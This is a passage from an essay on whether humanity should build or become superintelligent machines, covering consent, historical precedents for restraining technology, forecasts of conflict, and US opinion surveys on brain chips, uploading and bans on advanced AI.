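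The conclusion that people end up worse off depends on the assumption that life in the fully upgraded city is worth only 6. If it were worth 12, the same pressure to upgrade would leave them better off. For example, people who can't read are at a disadvantage among those who can, yet hardly anyone wishes that nobody had learned. So even if competition would lead everyone to upgrade, we can't infer from that whether they would be glad they had.

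### Changes nobody chose

Robin Hanson thinks people have rarely chosen changes on this scale. No council decided that humanity should take up farming or, later, industry. In *To Beat Aliens, We Must Become Aliens*, he asks whether people in each age would have prevented the next one if they had understood what was coming. Foragers were leisurely and egalitarian, and farming brought hard work, war and slavery. Farmers cared about religion and marriage, and people in industrial societies have largely abandoned both.

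Hanson polled people on Twitter, and by about two to one they thought that foragers and farmers would, by their own values, have wanted to block their successors. Majorities thought that prehuman primates would not have blocked humans, and that people today would not block an age of emulated minds. The poll illustrates Hanson's fear, though a poll of his readers is no evidence of what foragers wanted. He worries that some age will gain the power to stop all further change, especially if it has a world government, and that our descendants will then never spread through the universe.

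So Hanson fears the institution that Bostrom thought might be the only remedy. Both assume that a sufficiently united humanity could refuse a change. The foragers' failure to choose is therefore weak evidence about whether we can, because they could not consult one another or foresee what farming would lead to. Past changes are also hard to judge fairly, because everyone we can ask is a product of them.

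Governments have restrained some technologies. Chin and colleagues give the example of CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists found that they were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer is gradually recovering. This was in some ways an easy case, because few companies made CFCs, substitutes existed, and the chemicals gave no country power over another.

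Nuclear weapons give countries power over one another. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade, but only nine have them today. Treaties, inspections and pressure from allies slowed the spread without stopping it. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui went to prison after announcing in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and his work did not set off a race to produce more such children. But gene editing can't yet make a child more intelligent than its peers, so there has been little temptation to use it this way.

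Drugs in sport may be the closest comparison to the upgrade dilemma. Many athletes would rather nobody took them, but each has a reason to if rivals do. Testing has limited doping in most sports without ending it. But sports officials can test every medallist, whereas a government that wanted to restrict implants would have to monitor hospitals all over the world. It would also have to let doctors use implants to treat paralysis while forbidding the same devices to healthy people who wanted to think faster. Building superintelligence is easier to monitor because it currently takes enormous numbers of traceable chips.

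Several people have proposed ways for humanity to decide. The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity to set the pace of advanced AI, independently of companies and national governments (Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*). Chin and colleagues suggest that AI companies' obligations could grow with their importance to society, as they do for the largest banks. Regulators sort these banks into five categories with increasingly strict requirements, and keep the top one empty to discourage any bank from growing into it. Chin and colleagues also think the slowness of international institutions may be an advantage for a decision this large.

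An assembly could tell the world what a fair sample of people think after hearing the arguments, but it couldn't enforce its conclusions. The agreement between the United States and China in *AI 2040* includes enforcement, but two governments would be deciding for everyone else.

### Whose consent

Becoming superintelligent seems a more personal choice than building superintelligence, but it still affects other people. A patient consents to her own operation, while a company that builds a superintelligent machine exposes everybody to it. In the upgrade dilemma, however, every person who takes the implant makes life harder for those who don't.

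People are usually allowed to make life harder for their competitors. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill observed that anyone who succeeds in a crowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment. He argued that the losers have no right to be spared this unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. A woman doesn't need her colleagues' permission to learn Mandarin, and on Mill's reasoning she wouldn't need it to get an implant that made her somewhat quicker.

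But Mill's disappointed candidates can apply for another job, and the law protects them from the people who beat them. People who lose out to a superintelligence may have neither another chance nor legal protection. Someone who could outwit every court and army would have something closer to a private nuclear arsenal than to a qualification, and we don't treat owning an arsenal as a personal matter, however peaceful the owner. The more power someone gains, the stronger other people's claim to a say. That claim is negligible for a hearing aid, and about as strong for a superintelligent upload as for a superintelligent program. But a person has a special claim over her own body and mind that a company doesn't have over its data centre, so a ban on becoming superintelligent takes more from her than a ban on building a superintelligence takes from the company.

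Nobody could get everyone's consent to becoming superintelligent machines or to building them. If each person had a veto, a single objector could stop the rest. A majority vote may be fair, but the outvoted minority still hasn't agreed. Doing nothing also affects people who never agreed to it, such as a dying man who would have accepted the risk for a chance of treatment. Since every option imposes something on somebody, the most anyone can reasonably ask for is a way of deciding that people can accept even when they lose.

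Humanity currently has hardly any procedure for making this choice. In her essay on handover, Teslo asked where most of humanity was supposed to give its consent. She returned to the subject in *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo 2026), discussing an interview given by Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic. Lin expected AI to make nearly everyone on Earth permanently unemployable, and agreed that "people should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI". But he added that he lived in a bubble and would not meet those people.

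### Two forecasts of conflict

De Garis expected the anger to end in war. Political parties would form around the three camps as robots approached human intelligence. Assassins would kill the heads of companies that made artificial brains, and saboteurs would burn down robot factories. The Terrans would then take over the world government, which he expected to exist by the middle of the century, and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs. Having followed the Terrans' arguments closely, the Cosmists would have weapons ready and quickly strike back.

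Torres considered the same possibility in the October 2026 essay on whether the Singularity would lead to war. Torres complains that *AI 2040* does not carefully consider the transition from a world run by humans to one run by AIs. Torres estimates that nearly all of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth don't want superintelligence or any other digital posthumans to take over. Enthusiasts reply that people would change their minds if they understood what they were being offered, which Torres thinks highly dubious. Torres calls the scenario "a descriptive hypothesis of what might happen" and does not recommend conflict.

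The two forecasts differ in who would be fighting. De Garis's forecast requires two well-armed camps of roughly equal size. In Torres's account, a tiny group with enormous power faces nearly everybody else. That could lead to unrest or repression, but a war between armies seems less likely unless governments take opposite sides.

Disagreement alone doesn't produce a war. People have disagreed bitterly about abortion for decades, mostly without killing each other. De Garis thought superintelligence would be different because the Terrans would believe that humanity's survival was at stake and that they would soon be too weak to act. A credible agreement to go slowly would remove their belief that they would soon be too weak, and much of their reason to strike first.

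### De Garis's votes

De Garis based his picture of two evenly matched camps partly on votes he held at the end of his talks. He asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might decide to wipe humanity out. He reported that the vote usually split about evenly, and otherwise around 60 to 40 one way or the other. He concluded that the even split would make the war more bitter.

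People who choose to attend a lecture on godlike machines are unlikely to be typical, and this audience had just listened to de Garis. Self-selected samples can mislead even when they look representative. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared a nationally representative American sample with one from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research. The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, but its members' answers about AI differed substantially from those of the national sample.

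De Garis also noticed that most people were torn, as he was. This undermines his conclusion, because an undecided audience will split about evenly when it has to answer yes or no, and undecided people seldom start wars. Finally, he asked his audiences only about building artilects, not about becoming them.

### What surveys have found

Survey researchers have asked about becoming, though less often than about AI in general. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about brain chips that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Only 13% thought widespread use would be a good idea for society, 56% thought it would be a bad idea, and 31% weren't sure. About 78% would not want such a chip themselves, but 77% favoured brain chips that would help paralysed people move. Most respondents expected people to feel pressure to get the information-processing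 chips if they became common, so they seem to have anticipated the upgrade dilemma.

The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies which beings people include in their moral concern, surveyed 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) includes the survey's wording. In one question, the institute described uploading and presented the arguments that uploaded people might live longer, use fewer resources and think better, but might no longer be truly human and might neglect the real world. In another, it asked whether respondents supported people using future technology to upload their minds into computers. It also asked whether they agreed with statements such as "I support a global ban on the development of AI-enhanced humans".

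In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the institute reported that, of those who had an opinion, 59% opposed uploading, 71% supported a ban on AI-enhanced humans, and 72% supported a ban on robot-human hybrids. By comparison, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. There was no sign that Americans found becoming machines more acceptable than building them, and if anything they were more willing to ban becoming machines.

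However, the survey didn't define "AI-enhanced human". The institute can only presume that respondents were thinking of science fiction rather than hearing aids. Pew's figures on implants for paralysed people suggest that opinion depends heavily on what an implant is for.

In 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo reports that 67% viewed a future run by AI negatively, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. A world without work appealed to 20%, while 65% opposed it and 15% were unsure. 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

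| Subject | Answer | Survey of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Brain chips for faster thinking | 56% bad idea, 13% good idea | Pew, November 2021 |
| Uploading | 59% opposed | Sentience Institute, May–July 2023 |
| AI-enhanced humans | 71% for a global ban | Sentience Institute, May–July 2023 |
| Robot-human hybrids | 72% for a global ban | Sentience Institute, May–July 2023 |
| AI smarter than humans | 63% for a ban | Sentience Institute, May–July 2023 |
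| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% against | Blue Rose, published November 2026 |
| Whether superintelligent AI agents should exist | 45% want none | Blue Rose, published November 2026 |
| Legal rights for AI | 72% opposed | Blue Rose, published November 2026 |

The Sentience Institute left people without an opinion out of its percentages, while Pew and Blue Rose included them. Among Pew respondents with an opinion, 81% called brain chips for faster thinking a bad idea.

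In the Blue Rose answers, 59% of respondents reject living under superintelligent machines, but only 45% want none to exist. So at least 14% object to being ruled by such machines without wanting to prevent them from existing. These people might reject a handover but welcome Aguirre's powerful tools.

None of these surveys asked directly whether machines should replace humanity, but the Sentience Institute's regular survey comes close. *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports that 85% of respondents in 2026 thought sentient AI should be subservient to humans, and only 37% thought AI belonged in humanity's "moral circle". People therefore seem unlikely to regard machines as their heirs. About 69% supported a global ban on developing sentient AI, which would rule out Faggella's worthy successor, because he requires it to be conscious.

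The public may be closer to de Garis's audiences on building superintelligence than Torres suggests. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey in which just over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which is within the range of votes among de Garis's audiences. More people oppose being governed by AI or turning into it, but in every case a substantial minority is in favour or undecided. Torres's figure of 8.3 billion is therefore an exaggeration, at least for the United States.

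### What the answers can show

Slight differences in wording can change these figures. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 71% supported government regulation to slow AI, but 37% opposed the same regulation when asked whether they opposed it. These add up to 108%, so some people must have agreed with both statements. Surveys often find that people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. The items about enhanced humans and hybrids asked whether people supported a ban, so some of that support is probably due to the question format.

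Other poll questions can be read in more than one way. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which American adults chose between two statements about AI. 64% chose the statement that it would undermine people's sense of purpose by "replacing human beings in most tasks", and 36% chose the statement that it would help people find greater purpose by freeing them from "most routine tasks". Being replaced in most tasks is a much bigger change than being freed from routine ones, so some respondents may have been choosing between two different futures.

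Polls also differ on whether Americans want to stop AI development or only slow it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow it but not stop it, while a majority in the Blue Rose poll would have pressed the button. A button that works instantly and has no downsides is easier to like than a real ban. The finding that people want slower development is more robust. Hendrix (2026) collected five differently worded national polls from 2026 in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, and between 55% and 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

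Teslo interprets the Blue Rose results as a rejection of AI even when it goes right, since the questions described the futures its makers hope for. She suggests that people sense they would lose the influence their work now gives them. That may be true of many, but the percentages don't show why people answered as they did. Some may not have believed that an AI in charge would be kind. According to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and they were even more worried about people using AI to harm others. Someone worried about such misuse has little reason to trust a neighbour who has become superintelligent.

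All these samples are American, and Americans make up about 4% of the people a decision would affect. Majorities can also be wrong about what is good. Most of the philosophers who answered a survey question about uploading thought it would kill the person. Most ordinary respondents have probably never considered whether it would, and doing so could change their minds in either direction. Surveys are better evidence of whether people have consented than of what is good. Anyone who says that humanity wants to merge with machines or hand them control has to explain why so many people who were asked said no.

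They might say that people will change their minds. Many Americans were uneasy about "test-tube babies" until the first one was born healthy in 1978, and IVF is now routine. But familiarity has not made Americans less worried about AI so far. Gault reports that the share who expected sentient machines to be harmful rose from 69% in 2021 to more than 82% in 2026, on an unchanged questionnaire. Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the researchers, thinks attitudes may soften as people get to know particular AI systems. He also expects a growing divide between people who want to "coevolve with AI" and those who flatly oppose it, which sounds a lot like de Garis's camps.

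If people approved of their implants after getting them, their approval would count for less than approval of IVF because, like Paul's vampires, they would be judging the change with minds it had altered.
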